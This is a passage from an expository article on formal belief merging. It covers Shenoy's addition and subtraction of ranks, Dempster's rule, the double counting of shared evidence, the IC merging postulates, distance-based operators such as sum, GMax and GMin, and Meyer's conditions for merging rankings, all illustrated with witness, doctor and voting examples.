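Shenoy also defines a rule of subtraction, which removes a source's contribution. Suppose the radio station admits that it broadcast yesterday's bulletin by mistake. Subtracting the radio's ranks of 0 and 1 from the woman's final ranks of 1 and 0 gives 1 and −1, which normalise to 2 and 0. These are the ranks she would have had from the window alone. She can make this correction without remembering the order in which she learned things or redoing the rest of her reasoning.

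Shenoy says that only ranking theory makes it possible to recover the evidence in every case. This works because he requires every world to have a finite rank. Division undoes the multiplication of probabilities just as subtraction undoes the addition of ranks, but it fails when a probability is 0. A probability of 0 corresponds to an infinite rank, which his requirement excludes.

Ranks can be added even when the sources address different statements. Suppose one source holds that most Republicans are not pacifists, and gives pacifist Republicans rank 1. Another holds that most Quakers are pacifists, and gives Quakers who are not pacifists rank 2. Each source gives everything else rank 0. The sums rank all eight combinations of Republican, Quaker and pacifist, although each source addressed only two of these attributes. A Republican Quaker who is a pacifist has rank 1, and one who is not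 has rank 2. Someone who learns that a stranger is both a Republican and a Quaker will believe, with firmness 1, that he is a pacifist.

Thirty yes-or-no statements make more than a billion worlds, so listing every world quickly becomes impractical. Shenoy proves that addition satisfies three conditions that let a program find the merged ranks of a few statements without doing so. One condition is that, to find the merged ranks of the first source's statements, the program needs only the second source's ranks for the statements the two share. The sources above share only pacifism, and the second source by itself has no opinion on it, so adding its ranks doesn't change what the first holds about Republicans and pacifism.

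### Multiplying probabilities and Dempster's rule

If ranks are orders of magnitude of probabilities, adding them is the ranking version of multiplicative pooling, and subtracting K corresponds to rescaling the products so that they add up to 1. Both methods strengthen an opinion that several sources repeat. If two sources each give an orange coat a probability of 0.9, multiplicative pooling gives 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99, whereas averaging gives 0.9.

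Shenoy also compares his rule with Dempster's rule, the central rule of Dempster–Shafer theory. This theory assigns probability to sets of worlds as well as to single worlds, so a source can support "orange coat" without dividing its support between the two orange-coat worlds. Dempster's rule takes every pair of sets, one from each source, multiplies their probabilities and assigns the product to the set of worlds they share. It discards the products of pairs that share no world and rescales the rest.

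For example, suppose John puts 0.6 on the orange coat and 0.4, the chance that his testimony is worthless, on the set of all four worlds. Bill puts 0.8 on a dark coat with a pink Mercedes and 0.2 on the set of all worlds. The products are 0.48 for the contradictory pair, 0.12 for the orange coat, 0.32 for Bill's world and 0.08 for the set of all worlds. Discarding the 0.48 and dividing the others by their sum, 0.52, gives about 0.23, 0.62 and 0.15. This rule, too, is commutative and associative and strengthens repeated testimony. Combining John's opinion with itself raises his 0.6 to 0.84.

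All three methods fail when the sources are certain of contradictory things. Some versions of ranking theory allow infinite ranks for worlds that a person rules out absolutely. If John gives every dark-coat world an infinite rank and Bill gives every orange-coat world one, every total is infinite. No world can then have rank 0, and subtracting K would mean subtracting infinity from infinity. With probabilities, every product would be 0. *On Distinct Belief Functions in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Shenoy 2023) calls this total conflict for Dempster's rule and says that such sources cannot be combined. Shenoy's 1991 paper avoids the problem for ranks by requiring them to be finite. If only John has infinite ranks, the sum exists, but no number of witnesses with finite ranks can outweigh him.

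Large finite ranks can also produce surprising results. Suppose one source gives Jeff rank 0, Tom rank 5 and Ed rank 20 as the murderer, and another gives Ed 0, Tom 5 and Jeff 20. The totals are 20 for Jeff and Ed and 10 for Tom, so the police believe with firmness 10 that Tom did it, although neither source suspected him. This is sound reasoning by elimination if each source has strong, separate evidence that clears one man, but a serious mistake if the sources exaggerate. Judea Pearl collected examples in which Dempster's rule gives unintuitive results, and Shenoy replies that most of them arise because the evidence is not independent.

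### What independence requires

In 1991 Shenoy only sketched what it means for two rankings to be independent and wrote that a full answer deserved a separate paper. His 2023 paper defends a simple test, which he applies to Spohn's theory, Dempster–Shafer theory and probability. Two bodies of evidence are independent if combining them does not count any uncertain knowledge twice. Counting certain knowledge twice does no harm, because doubling a ranking that contains only zeros and infinities leaves it unchanged.

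Dempster's formal definition treats each source's opinion as the result of an underlying random variable, such as whether the witness could see properly, and requires these variables to be independent of each other. Shenoy accepts this definition but points out that people who build models often have no such variable to examine, so he uses the test of double counting instead.

Independence in this sense means that, once the colour of the coat is fixed, a mistake by one witness does not make a mistake by the other more likely. The witnesses' statements can still be related, because two good witnesses who saw the same coat will usually agree. Witnesses who have never spoken to each other can fail to be independent. If the street lamp makes dark cloth look orange, it can mislead everyone in the street, and ten people who report an orange coat then provide much less evidence than ten independent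 witnesses would.

### One report that arrives twice

Adding ranks fails most clearly when a single report reaches the police by two routes. Suppose two officers separately record and file the first Bill's statement, and a clerk treats the two files as two sources. Without the duplicate, John and Bill's merged ranks were 0, 3, 1 and 4 for worlds 11, 10, 01 and 00, and the police suspected Jeff. With Bill counted twice, the totals are 4, 10, 3 and 9, which normalise to 1, 7, 0 and 6. The duplicate file thus leads the police to believe the coat was dark and arrest Ed.

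Taking the maximum of the ranks instead of their sum avoids this, since repeating a rank doesn't change the maximum. The highest ranks of the four worlds across the three files are 2, 5, 3 and 3, which normalise to 0, 3, 1 and 1. The police suspect Jeff again, no matter how many copies of Bill's statement they have.

The maximum also has a drawback, because two witnesses who independently disbelieve in a dark coat with firmness 2 provide no more support than one. In the example, belief in the pink Mercedes also falls from 3 to 1. John disbelieves world 00 because of the coat and Bill because of the car, but the maximum keeps only one of these separate reasons.

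The clerk also has to take the maximum over all the files before normalising. If he merges John's statement with one copy of Bill's and normalises, he gets 0, 3, 1 and 1. Merging this result with the other copy gives 2, 5, 1 and 3, or 1, 4, 0 and 2 after normalising, so the police again conclude that the coat was dark. With the sum, normalising early does not change the final result.

In most real cases, the sources share some of their evidence but not all of it. Suppose two databases each give the dark coat rank 2. In each database, 1 comes from a shop receipt that both include, and 1 comes from a witness that the other does not include. The correct total is 3, but adding the ranks gives 4 and taking the maximum gives 2.

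Some researchers have responded to overlapping evidence by designing variants of Dempster's rule. Shenoy objects that this requires another rule for choosing among them. He agrees with Shafer that it is better to keep Dempster's rule and describe the shared evidence explicitly, using a finer set of possibilities. For Bill's two files, this means distinguishing what Bill said from what colour the coat was. Each file is evidence about what he said, with a force of, say, 5. His statement is evidence about the coat's colour, with a force of 2.

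| Possibility | First file | Second file | Bill's statement as evidence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill said "dark", and the coat was dark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bill said "dark", and the coat was orange | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Bill did not say "dark", and the coat was dark | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Bill did not say "dark", and the coat was orange | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

Together, the files make the police very sure of what Bill said, with firmness 10. But the police disbelieve in an orange coat with a firmness of only 2, and a hundred more copies would not change that. Addition now gives the right answer, but only because someone knew that both files came from Bill. A reader who hears about the Amazon tigers from a newspaper and a television documentary may be unable to find out that both relied on the same zoologist.

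### A shared starting opinion

Sources can also share beliefs that they held before they had any evidence. Let r be the claim that a patient has a certain rare disease. Two doctors know that the disease is rare, so each starts with rank 3 for r and 0 for ¬r. Each then runs a different, independent test. Both results favour r with a force of 2, so each adds 2 to that doctor's rank for ¬r. Each doctor now has 3 for r and 2 for ¬r, or 1 and 0 after normalising, and still believes that the patient does not have the disease.

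| | r (disease) | ¬r (no disease) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared starting ranks | 3 | 0 |
| Evidence from each test | 0 | 2 |
| Each doctor's final ranks | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of the doctors' final ranks | 2 | 0 |
| Starting ranks counted once, plus both tests | 3 | 4 |
| The same, normalised | 0 | 1 |

Adding the doctors' final ranks makes the disbelief in r firmer than either doctor's. But someone who knew that the disease was rare and saw both test results would believe, with firmness 1, that the patient has it. The sum is wrong because it counts the rarity of the disease twice, once for each doctor. The error grows with the number of doctors. If ten doctors each run a separate test and get the same result, adding their final ranks gives disbelief in the disease with firmness 10, while the evidence supports belief in it with firmness 17.

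Taking the maximum does not help, since it leaves r at 1 and ¬r at 0. Any rule that always preserves what the sources agree on will get this case wrong, because both doctors reject the right conclusion.

The same thing happens with probabilities. Suppose the starting odds of the disease are 1 to 1,000 and each positive test multiplies them by 100. Each doctor ends up with odds of 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 per cent. Linear and geometric pooling both leave the probability at 9 per cent, and multiplicative pooling lowers it to about 1 per cent. The correct odds given both tests are 10 to 1, or about 91 per cent. Dietrich and List argue that geometric pooling suits opinions based on shared information and multiplicative pooling suits opinions based on private information. The doctors' opinions rest on both kinds, so neither rule fits them as it stands. Multiplying the doctors' odds and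 dividing once by the starting odds gives the correct 10 to 1.

Shenoy's rule of subtraction is the corresponding correction for ranks. Adding the doctors' final ranks and subtracting the shared starting ranks once gives −1 for r and 0 for ¬r, which normalise to 0 and 1. With n sources, we subtract the shared starting ranks n − 1 times. If the doctors had started from different ranks, subtracting each doctor's starting ranks would still recover the evidence, but someone would have to choose which starting ranks to add it to.

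The repair requires knowing the doctors' starting ranks, which can't be worked out from their final ranks. Imagine two other doctors who began with no opinion and whose tests each counted against the disease with a force of 1. They would also end up with 1 for r and 0 for ¬r, but for them the plain sum, 2 and 0, would be correct. The final rankings are identical in the two cases but the right conclusions are opposite, so no merging operator that receives only the final rankings can be right in both. Philippe Smets, another Dempster–Shafer theorist, similarly wrote that nobody can recognise independence merely by comparing the two opinions. A hospital that wants to combine its doctors' judgments therefore has to ask for their test results, or for what they believed before the tests.

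## Merging plain beliefs: postulates and distances

Most sources do not supply ranks. A witness describing a coat or a database listing entries usually gives no number for how firmly to believe the information. Much of the research on merging therefore starts from belief bases without ranks. The operator takes a profile of bases and returns a single base, and it must supply any degrees of plausibility it uses.

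Logicians had studied revision by writing down postulates, which are conditions that any reasonable method should meet. Konieczny and Pino Pérez did the same for merging in 1998.

### The six postulates of 1998

In the table, E is a profile, ⋀E is the conjunction of all its bases, and Δ(E) is the merged base. E₁ ⊔ E₂ is the profile that contains all the bases of E₁ and of E₂. The sign ⊨ means "implies", and ≡ means "is equivalent to". Two profiles are equivalent if we can pair off their bases so that each pair is logically equivalent. Each base is consistent by itself. The formulation follows Delgrande and colleagues.

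| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| KP1 | Δ(E) is consistent | The merged base does not contradict itself. |
| KP2 | If ⋀E is consistent, then Δ(E) ≡ ⋀E | If the sources do not conflict, accept everything they say and nothing more. |
| KP3 | If E₁ ≡ E₂, then Δ(E₁) ≡ Δ(E₂) | The wording and order of the bases make no difference. |
| KP4 | If K₁ ∧ K₂ is inconsistent, then Δ(K₁ ⊔ K₂) does not imply K₁ | When two sources conflict, the result does not simply side with one of them. |
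| KP5 | Δ(E₁) ∧ Δ(E₂) ⊨ Δ(E₁ ⊔ E₂) | If two groups' results both leave a world open, so does the result for everyone together. |
| KP6 | If Δ(E₁) ∧ Δ(E₂) is consistent, then Δ(E₁ ⊔ E₂) ⊨ Δ(E₁) ∧ Δ(E₂) | If there are any such worlds, the result for everyone leaves open no others. |

To illustrate KP5 and KP6, suppose two police teams interview different witnesses. The first team's merged testimony leaves Jeff and Ed as suspects, and the second team's leaves Ed and Tom. KP5 requires that merging all the testimony leave Ed as a suspect, and KP6 requires that it also clear Jeff and Tom.

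KP2 gives the wrong answer for the two doctors who share a starting opinion, since both reject the conclusion that their tests together support. KP4 is a fairness condition, appropriate only if neither source is more reliable than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly describes belief merging as the study of "independent and equally reliable sources".

### Why repetition has to count

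A majority operator lets a view prevail if enough sources repeat it. An arbitration operator tries to respect every differing view. Konieczny and Pino Pérez first expressed this contrast with two further postulates, in which φⁿ stands for n copies of the base φ:

- (maj) for some n, Δ(E ⊔ φⁿ) ⊨ φ
- (arb) for every n, Δ(E ⊔ φⁿ) ≡ Δ(E ⊔ φ)

Under (arb), the result of merging depends on which views are held, but not on how many people hold each one. No operator can satisfy this strict condition together with KP1 to KP6. To prove this, let φ be any statement that could be true or false, such as "the coat was orange", and merge it with its negation.

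1. By KP1, Δ(φ ⊔ ¬φ) is consistent, so it has a model. That model makes either φ or ¬φ true. Suppose it makes φ true. (The argument for ¬φ is the same with the two exchanged.)
2. By KP2, merging φ alone gives φ. So Δ(φ ⊔ ¬φ) and Δ(φ) are consistent with each other.
3. By KP6, merging everything in those two profiles gives a result that implies φ. That is, Δ(φ ⊔ φ ⊔ ¬φ) ⊨ φ.
4. By (arb), the second copy of φ changes nothing, so Δ(φ ⊔ ¬φ) ⊨ φ as well.
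5. KP4 forbids this, because φ and ¬φ contradict each other.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. Merging φ with ¬φ can only produce something like a tie, and KP6 makes one more φ break it. Whether the extra φ should break the tie depends on whether it comes from an independent witness or a duplicate file, but the profile is the same in both cases.

Konieczny and Pino Pérez responded by weakening their definition of arbitration. Meyer thought KP4 and KP6 were at fault and kept the strict condition.

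### Adding constraints

Sometimes the merged result has to respect a fact or rule that does not come from any of the sources. For example, the police know that Tom cannot drive, and a committee may have room for only two papers. Konieczny and Pino Pérez's later version of the postulates (2002) includes such a fact or rule as an integrity constraint, μ. The merged base is written Δμ(E), and an operator that satisfies all nine postulates is called an IC merging operator.

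| | Condition |
|---|---|
| IC0 | Δμ(E) ⊨ μ |
| IC1 | Δμ(E) is consistent whenever μ is |
| IC2 | Δμ(E) ≡ ⋀E ∧ μ, unless ⋀E contradicts μ |
| IC3 | Δμ₁(E₁) ≡ Δμ₂(E₂) whenever E₁ ≡ E₂ and μ₁ ≡ μ₂ |
| IC4 | When K₁ and K₂ both imply μ, Δμ(K₁ ⊔ K₂) is consistent with both of them or with neither |
| IC5 | Δμ(E₁) ∧ Δμ(E₂) ⊨ Δμ(E₁ ⊔ E₂) |
| IC6 | Δμ(E₁ ⊔ E₂) ⊨ Δμ(E₁) ∧ Δμ(E₂), unless the right-hand side is inconsistent |
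| IC7 | Δμ₁(E) ∧ μ₂ ⊨ Δμ₁∧μ₂(E) |
| IC8 | Δμ₁∧μ₂(E) ⊨ Δμ₁(E) ∧ μ₂, unless the right-hand side is inconsistent |

IC0 requires the result to satisfy the constraint. IC1 to IC6 correspond to the six older postulates, and all but IC4 are almost unchanged.

IC4 is stronger than KP4. Suppose one source believes that world 11 is actual, another believes that 00 is, and an operator returns {11, 10}. This satisfies KP4, since the result does not imply either source's belief. It violates IC4 because the result includes the first source's world but not the second's. Since IC4 and IC1 together imply KP4, the proof against strict arbitration also applies to IC merging operators.

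IC7 and IC8 apply when the constraint becomes tighter. If the merged testimony leaves Jeff and Ed as suspects, and the police then establish that Jeff was abroad, merging again under the new constraint must leave only Ed. Anyone the testimony had already cleared stays cleared, as long as some suspect remains.

A later form of the majority postulate requires that for any profiles E₁ and E₂ there is some n such that Δμ(E₁ ⊔ E₂ⁿ) ⊨ Δμ(E₂). This condition is weak because it sets no upper bound on n. The later arbitration postulate is much easier to state in terms of worlds than in terms of formulas.

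### Every such operator orders the worlds

The postulates restrict a merged base without showing how to compute one. By the representation theorem, however, every IC merging operator orders the worlds by plausibility, with ties allowed, and returns the most plausible worlds that the constraint permits. The ordering depends on the profile but not on the constraint.

Konieczny and Pino Pérez call a rule that gives every profile such an ordering a syncretic assignment if it meets six conditions:

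1. Worlds that satisfy every base in the profile are tied with one another.
2. They are more plausible than all other worlds.
3. Equivalent profiles have the same ordering.
4. When the profile consists of two bases, for every model of one there is a model of the other that is at least as plausible.
5. If one world is at least as plausible as another for each of two groups, it is at least as plausible for the two groups together.
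6. If, in addition, one group finds it strictly more plausible, so do the two groups together.

Every syncretic assignment yields an IC merging operator, and every IC merging operator comes from one.

Merging under a constraint that permits only two worlds shows how the operator orders them. By IC1, the result contains at least one of the two. If it contains only one, that world is the more plausible, and if it contains both, they are tied.

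IC7 and IC8 guarantee that these comparisons are transitive. Suppose 11 beats 10, 10 beats 01, and the constraint permits all three. If the result contained 01, then by IC7 it would still contain 01 when only 10 and 01 are permitted, which is false because 10 beats 01. The result cannot contain 10 either, because 11 beats 10. So the result is 11 alone, and by IC7 and IC8 it stays 11 alone when we remove 10, which means 11 beats 01.

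Majority operators correspond to assignments that meet one further condition. If a group finds one world strictly more plausible than another, then adding enough copies of that group to any profile makes the first world strictly more plausible in the combined profile. Arbitration operators, in the later and weaker sense, need a different condition. Suppose one source finds world w strictly more plausible than w′, the other finds w strictly more plausible than w″, and the two sources together find w′ and w″ equally plausible. Then the two together must find w strictly more plausible than both w′ and w″. Konieczny and Pino Pérez describe this as choosing the median possibility.

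The theorem also applies to a profile with only one base, so every operator has a plausibility ordering for John's base and another for Bill's. By condition 3, both versions of Bill's base have the same ordering.

### Counting differences

The most common way to build the orderings uses the Hamming distance between two worlds, which is the number of atoms (elementary statements such as p or q) on which they differ. Worlds 11 and 10 are at distance 1, and 11 and 00 are at distance 2. The distance from a world to a base is its distance to the nearest model of that base.

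Meyer points out that these distances form a ranking. The models of the base have distance 0, and the distance of any other world increases with the number of atoms that would have to change. John's base is p and Bill's is ¬p ∧ q, which gives the following distances.

| World | Coat | Car | John | Bill | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | orange | pink Mercedes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | orange | other | 0 | 2 | 2 |
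| 01 | dark | pink Mercedes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 00 | dark | other | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Adding the distances and keeping the worlds with the lowest total leaves 11 and 01, so the police believe that the car was a pink Mercedes and have no opinion about the coat. This was also the best result from maximal consistent subsets, but that method's result depended on whether the clerk recorded Bill's testimony as one sentence or two.

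The distances give Bill a firmness of 1 in the dark coat and 1 in the Mercedes, and treat the two beliefs as independent. This suits the first Bill, if he is equally sure of both, but not the second, who only inferred the car from the coat.

The drastic distance is cruder. It is 0 between a world and itself and 1 between any two different worlds, so the sum counts how many sources are wrong in each world. For John and Bill, one source is wrong in each of 11, 10 and 01, so all three remain and the police no longer believe in the Mercedes. They keep this belief under the Hamming distance because Bill is wrong about two things in 10 and only one in 11.

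Bloch, Lang and colleagues (2018), in *Morphologic for knowledge dynamics*, describe distance-based merging geometrically. With three atoms, the eight worlds are the corners of a cube, and its edges join worlds that differ in one atom. Each base is a set of corners. If the sets have no corner in common, we expand all of them at once along the edges, one step at a time, until they do. The first worlds they share are those whose largest distance from any base is smallest.

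### Two experts and two shares

Suppose one financial expert predicts that shares A and B will both rise, and another predicts that both will fall. If a and b stand for the claims that A and B will rise, the experts' bases are a ∧ b and ¬a ∧ ¬b.

| World | Share A | Share B | First expert | Second expert | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | rises | rises | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | rises | falls | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
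| 01 | falls | rises | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 00 | falls | falls | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The sum leaves all four worlds tied, so the client has no opinion. The maximum leaves only worlds 10 and 01, so the client believes that exactly one share will rise, although neither expert predicted it.

The plain maximum is not an IC merging operator. A distance-based operator satisfies all nine postulates only if the order of the sources does not affect how it combines their distances, and adding a source equally far from two worlds never changes how those worlds compare. The maximum fails the second requirement. If the only source is at distance 0 from one world and 1 from another, the first world is better. If a second source is then added at distance 1 from both, the maximum is 1 for each world, so they tie.

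Konieczny and Pino Pérez fixed this with GMax. It lists each world's distances from largest to smallest, then compares the lists by their largest distances, by their second-largest if those are equal, and so on. For the two experts, worlds 11 and 00 have the list (2, 0) and worlds 10 and 01 have (1, 1), so the result is the same as with the maximum. Whatever distance we use, GMax is an arbitration operator in the later sense and the sum is a majority operator.

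The example also shows that the sum with Hamming distance is not an arbitration operator. The first expert finds 10 more plausible than 00, the second finds 10 more plausible than 11, and the sum ranks 00 and 11 equally. An arbitration operator would then have to rank 10 strictly ahead of both, but the sum does not. With the drastic distance, the sum and GMax always agree, so the same operator belongs to both classes.

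If one more expert joins the first in predicting that both shares will rise, the sums for 11, 10, 01 and 00 are 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the client believes that both will rise. Under GMax, the client still believes that exactly one will rise, however many such experts join, because 11 remains at distance 2 from the dissenter's prediction, while 10 and 01 are each at most 1 from every expert's prediction.

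Repeating an opinion can change the result of GMax, as the proof against strict arbitration implies. If one expert says that share A will rise and another that it will fall, both possibilities have the list (1, 0) and are tied. When a second expert predicts a rise, the lists become (1, 0, 0) for a rise and (1, 1, 0) for a fall, so GMax selects the rise, which is the majority opinion. Under the plain maximum, the two possibilities stay tied at 1 however many experts join either side, so it satisfies strict arbitration, but it violates IC6.

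These operators return only the best worlds and discard the rest of the merged ordering, so merging in stages can change the result. Merging the beliefs of two experts who predict that both shares will rise gives the base a ∧ b, which does not show that two experts held this belief. Merging this base with the pessimist's using the sum operator leaves all four worlds tied, whereas merging all three experts' bases at once gives a ∧ b. Adding ranks gives the same result however the sources are grouped.

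### A vote among neighbours

Konieczny and Pino Pérez illustrate the difference between the sum and GMax with the owners of flats in one building. The chairman proposes a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park. The constraint is the chairman's warning that building two or more of them will raise the rent. Two owners want all three and do not mind if the rent rises. The third wants nothing built and no rent increase. The fourth wants the tennis court and the car park without a rent increase.

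| Outcome | First and second owners | Third owner | Fourth owner | Sum | List for GMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, rent rises | 0 each | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4, 1, 0, 0 |
| Tennis court only, no increase | 2 each | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2, 2, 1, 1 |
| Car park only, no increase | 2 each | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2, 2, 1, 1 |
| Nothing, no increase | 3 each | 0 | 2 | 8 | 3, 3, 2, 0 |
| All three, no increase (forbidden) | 0 each | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3, 0, 0, 0 |

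The sum selects all three facilities with a higher rent, which is exactly what the first two owners want and as far as possible from what the third wants. GMax selects either the tennis court or the car park, with no increase. If the council then refused permission for a car park, IC7 and IC8 would guarantee, without any recalculation, that GMax selects the tennis court.

The bases in this example express wishes, and the formal theory treats wishes and beliefs alike. GMax's answer is attractive because it leaves no one with a very bad outcome. That is a reason to choose one building plan over another, but it isn't evidence on a question of fact, such as what the murderer wore.

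### Where the operators came from

Several of these methods are older than the postulates. Revesz (1993), in *On the Semantics of Theory Change*, introduced arbitration as an alternative to revision. In arbitration, new information is neither better nor worse than old, but "one voice against a set of others", so the order in which information arrives should not matter. One of Revesz's examples inspired Konieczny and Pino Pérez's operator based on the maximum, and some of the IC postulates are also his.

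Lin and Mendelzon (1999) proposed the sum in *Knowledge Base Merging by Majority*, and Revesz independently proposed it under the name weighted model fitting.

Liberatore and Schaerf (1998), in *Arbitration (or how to merge knowledge bases)*, instead build arbitration from revision. They revise each of two bases by the other and accept the disjunction of the results. Revising the first expert's forecast by the second's gives 00, and revising in the other direction gives 11, so the client believes that the shares will both rise or both fall. The method is symmetrical, but Konieczny and Pino Pérez note that such operators do not extend easily to more than two bases.

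### Losing a belief that every source shares

The two experts disagree about the direction of the market but agree that the shares will move together. The sum operator loses this shared belief, and GMax replaces it with its opposite. Both are IC merging operators, so the postulates do not guarantee that the merged result keeps a belief held by every source.

This is surprising because unanimity seems like a minimal requirement. Konieczny and Pino Pérez distinguish two versions of it. Under the first, any permitted world that satisfies every base must remain possible in the merged result. This follows from IC2. Under the second, the merged base must imply every statement that all the bases imply, provided that the constraint is consistent with at least one source's beliefs. This is equivalent to requiring that the result include only worlds that at least one source considers possible, and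 it does not follow from the nine postulates.

They defend the second version with the example of several doctors who recommend different treatments. Choosing one treatment is better than mixing several. But the requirement also excludes compromises that no source proposed, such as building only a tennis court.

The GMin operator satisfies the second version and all the IC postulates. It lists each world's distances from smallest to largest and again compares the lists in dictionary order. For the experts, 11 and 00 each have the list (0, 2), while 10 and 01 each have (1, 1). GMin therefore selects 11 and 00 and keeps the belief that the shares move together.

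Which answer is right depends on how the experts make mistakes. Suppose each expert is wrong about each share with probability 0.1, independently of all other mistakes. Whichever world is actual, exactly two of the four predictions are wrong, so the probability of getting these forecasts is 0.1² × 0.9², or 0.0081. The forecasts then don't favour any world, and the tie given by the sum is correct. If an expert who misjudges the market usually gets both shares wrong, 11 and 00 are more likely, which matches the result of GMin. GMax is suitable only if experts are often wrong about one share but hardly ever about both. The postulates permit all three operators, and belief bases contain no information about how mistakes are correlated.

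*On consensus in belief merging* (2018) examines another modest-sounding demand, that the merged base be consistent with each source's base. No operator can satisfy it together with both IC2 and IC6, although it is compatible with either one alone. The proof resembles the one against strict arbitration. If the result of merging φ with ¬φ is consistent with φ, then by IC2 and IC6 the result of merging φ, φ and ¬φ implies φ, which is inconsistent with the third source, ¬φ.

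One family of operators in the same paper violates both IC6 and IC8 instead. These operators keep every permitted world unless some other permitted world is at least as close to all the bases and closer to at least one. This leaves 11 and 01 for John and Bill, as the sum does, and all four worlds for the two experts.

### What the postulates do not settle

Haret, Pfandler and Woltran (2016), in *Beyond IC Postulates*, argue that the nine postulates do too little to distinguish between operators. In their example, three reviewers advise a committee that cannot accept all three papers under review. The first reviewer would accept only papers 1 and 2. The second would reject both and has no opinion on paper 3. The third would accept papers 1 and 3 and has no opinion on paper 2.

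| Accepted papers | First reviewer | Second reviewer | Third reviewer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Every other permitted outcome has a sum of 4. The sum therefore accepts paper 1 and leaves open whether to accept one of the others as well. GMax accepts paper 1 alone, and GMin accepts paper 1 with exactly one of the others. The choice of operator affects whether paper 2 can be accepted, and the postulates give no reason to choose one operator over another.

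Haret and colleagues propose fourteen further properties, most adapted from voting theory. Some hold for every IC merging operator and so do not help in choosing one, but others distinguish between operators. One property concerns a database engineer who discovers that two atoms stand for the same thing. She can replace one with the other everywhere, or leave the bases unchanged and add a constraint that the two are equivalent. The property requires that any outcome that survives the second procedure also survive the first, but Haret and colleagues show that this can fail.

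The Hamming distance records how many atoms a source is wrong about but not which ones. Konieczny and Pino Pérez describe two worlds that are each at distance 1 from all four bases in a profile. In one world all four sources are wrong about the same atom, while in the other each is wrong about a different atom. Every operator based on these distances must treat the two worlds alike. But if the four sources were witnesses who saw the coat under a street lamp that makes dark cloth look orange, a shared mistake about the coat would be far more likely than four unrelated ones. Conflict-based operators can distinguish the two worlds because they keep the set of disputed atoms instead of its size.

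The distance also depends on which statements count as atoms. If c is the claim that the two shares will move together, the market can be described with a and c instead of a and b. The first expert's forecast then becomes a ∧ c and the second's becomes ¬a ∧ c. Their beliefs about the four worlds are unchanged, but their forecasts now differ in one atom instead of two.

| Share A | Share B | First expert | Second expert | Sum | List for GMax |
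|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rises | rises | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| rises | falls | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2, 1 |
| falls | rises | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2, 1 |
| falls | falls | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 |

With both operators, the merged beliefs now imply that the shares will move together. With the old atoms, the GMax result implied that they would move in opposite directions. IC3 allows this change because it applies only to equivalent formulas written with the same atoms.

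## What a merged ranking should satisfy

The Hamming distance introduces degrees of plausibility that the sources never gave. If a source has its own degrees, it can provide its whole ranking, and nobody has to choose a distance. In 2000, Meyer used this approach in operators that merge a profile of rankings into a single ranking. He proposed six conditions for them, E1 to E6.

### Meyer's six conditions

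In the table, κᵢ(w) is the rank that source i gives world w, and Δ(w) is the rank of w after merging.

| | Condition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Δ(w) = 0 for some world w. | The merged beliefs must be consistent. |
| E2 | If every source gives v the same rank k, every source gives w at least k, and some source gives w more than k, then Δ(v) < Δ(w). | If the sources do not conflict, accept everything they believe. |
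| E3 | If κᵢ(v) ≤ κᵢ(w) for every source i, then Δ(v) ≤ Δ(w). | If all the sources find v at least as plausible as w, so should the result. |
| E4 | If Δ(v) ≤ Δ(w), then κᵢ(v) ≤ κᵢ(w) for at least one source i. | Every comparison in the result needs the support of some source. |
| E5 | If Δ(v) ≤ Δ(w) for each of several groups merged separately, then Δ(v) ≤ Δ(w) for all of them merged together. | This is E3 for groups. |
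| E6 | If Δ(v) ≤ Δ(w) for all the groups merged together, then Δ(v) ≤ Δ(w) for at least one group merged separately. | This is E4 for groups. |

E1 and E2 carry over the postulates KP1 and KP2 for belief bases. When k is 0, E2 puts the worlds that fit every source's beliefs ahead of all others. E2 applies only if the sources agree on the rank of v. Without that restriction, it would rule out the maximum as a merging operator. For example, suppose two sources give v ranks 0 and 3, and give w ranks 1 and 3. Then v is more plausible than w according to the first source and equally plausible according to the second, but the maximum is 3 for both worlds.

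E4 is a partial converse of the unanimity condition. It allows Δ(v) ≤ Δ(w) only if at least one source ranks v at least as plausible as w. So if every source ranks w strictly more plausible than v, the merged ranking must too. E3 alone does not guarantee this, since a rule that gave every world rank 0 would satisfy E3.

These conditions leave much of the merged ranking undetermined. For worlds 11, 10, 01 and 00, John's ranks were 0, 0, 3 and 3, and the first Bill's were 2, 5, 0 and 3. Both men find 11 strictly more plausible than 00, so by E4 the police must too. By E3, 11 must be at least as plausible as 10, and 01 at least as plausible as 00. But the six conditions don't determine whether 11 is more plausible than 01, so they don't settle whether to arrest Jeff or Ed.

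Meyer regards E1 to E4 as basic and is less sure of E5 and E6, because one operator that he considers reasonable violates them. The operator adds the ranks and breaks ties in favour of the world on which the sources differ less, measured by the sum of the pairwise differences in rank. Suppose three sources rank world v at 1, 1 and 4, and world w at 0, 3 and 3. The ranks add up to 6 for each world, and so do the differences, so v and w tie. If a fourth source ranks both worlds at 3, E5 requires that v and w still tie when all four sources are merged. The ranks now add up to 9 for each world, but the differences add up to 11 for v and 9 for w, so the operator puts w ahead.

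### Commutative, arbitration and majority operators

Meyer adds three optional conditions, each of which picks out a class of operators.

- (Comm) The order of the sources makes no difference.
- (Arb) Adding n copies of a ranking to a profile has the same result as adding one copy, for every n.
- (Maj) For any profile and any ranking κ, there is some n such that, after adding n copies of κ, the merged ranking makes v strictly more plausible than w whenever κ does.

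Delgrande, Dubois and Lang (2006), in *Iterated revision as prioritized merging*, give an example that supports the first. Someone comes home to three phone messages from friends who independently describe a party she missed. The order of the messages carries no information about the party. Meyer still leaves (Comm) optional, because an operator can use a source's place in the list to represent its reliability.

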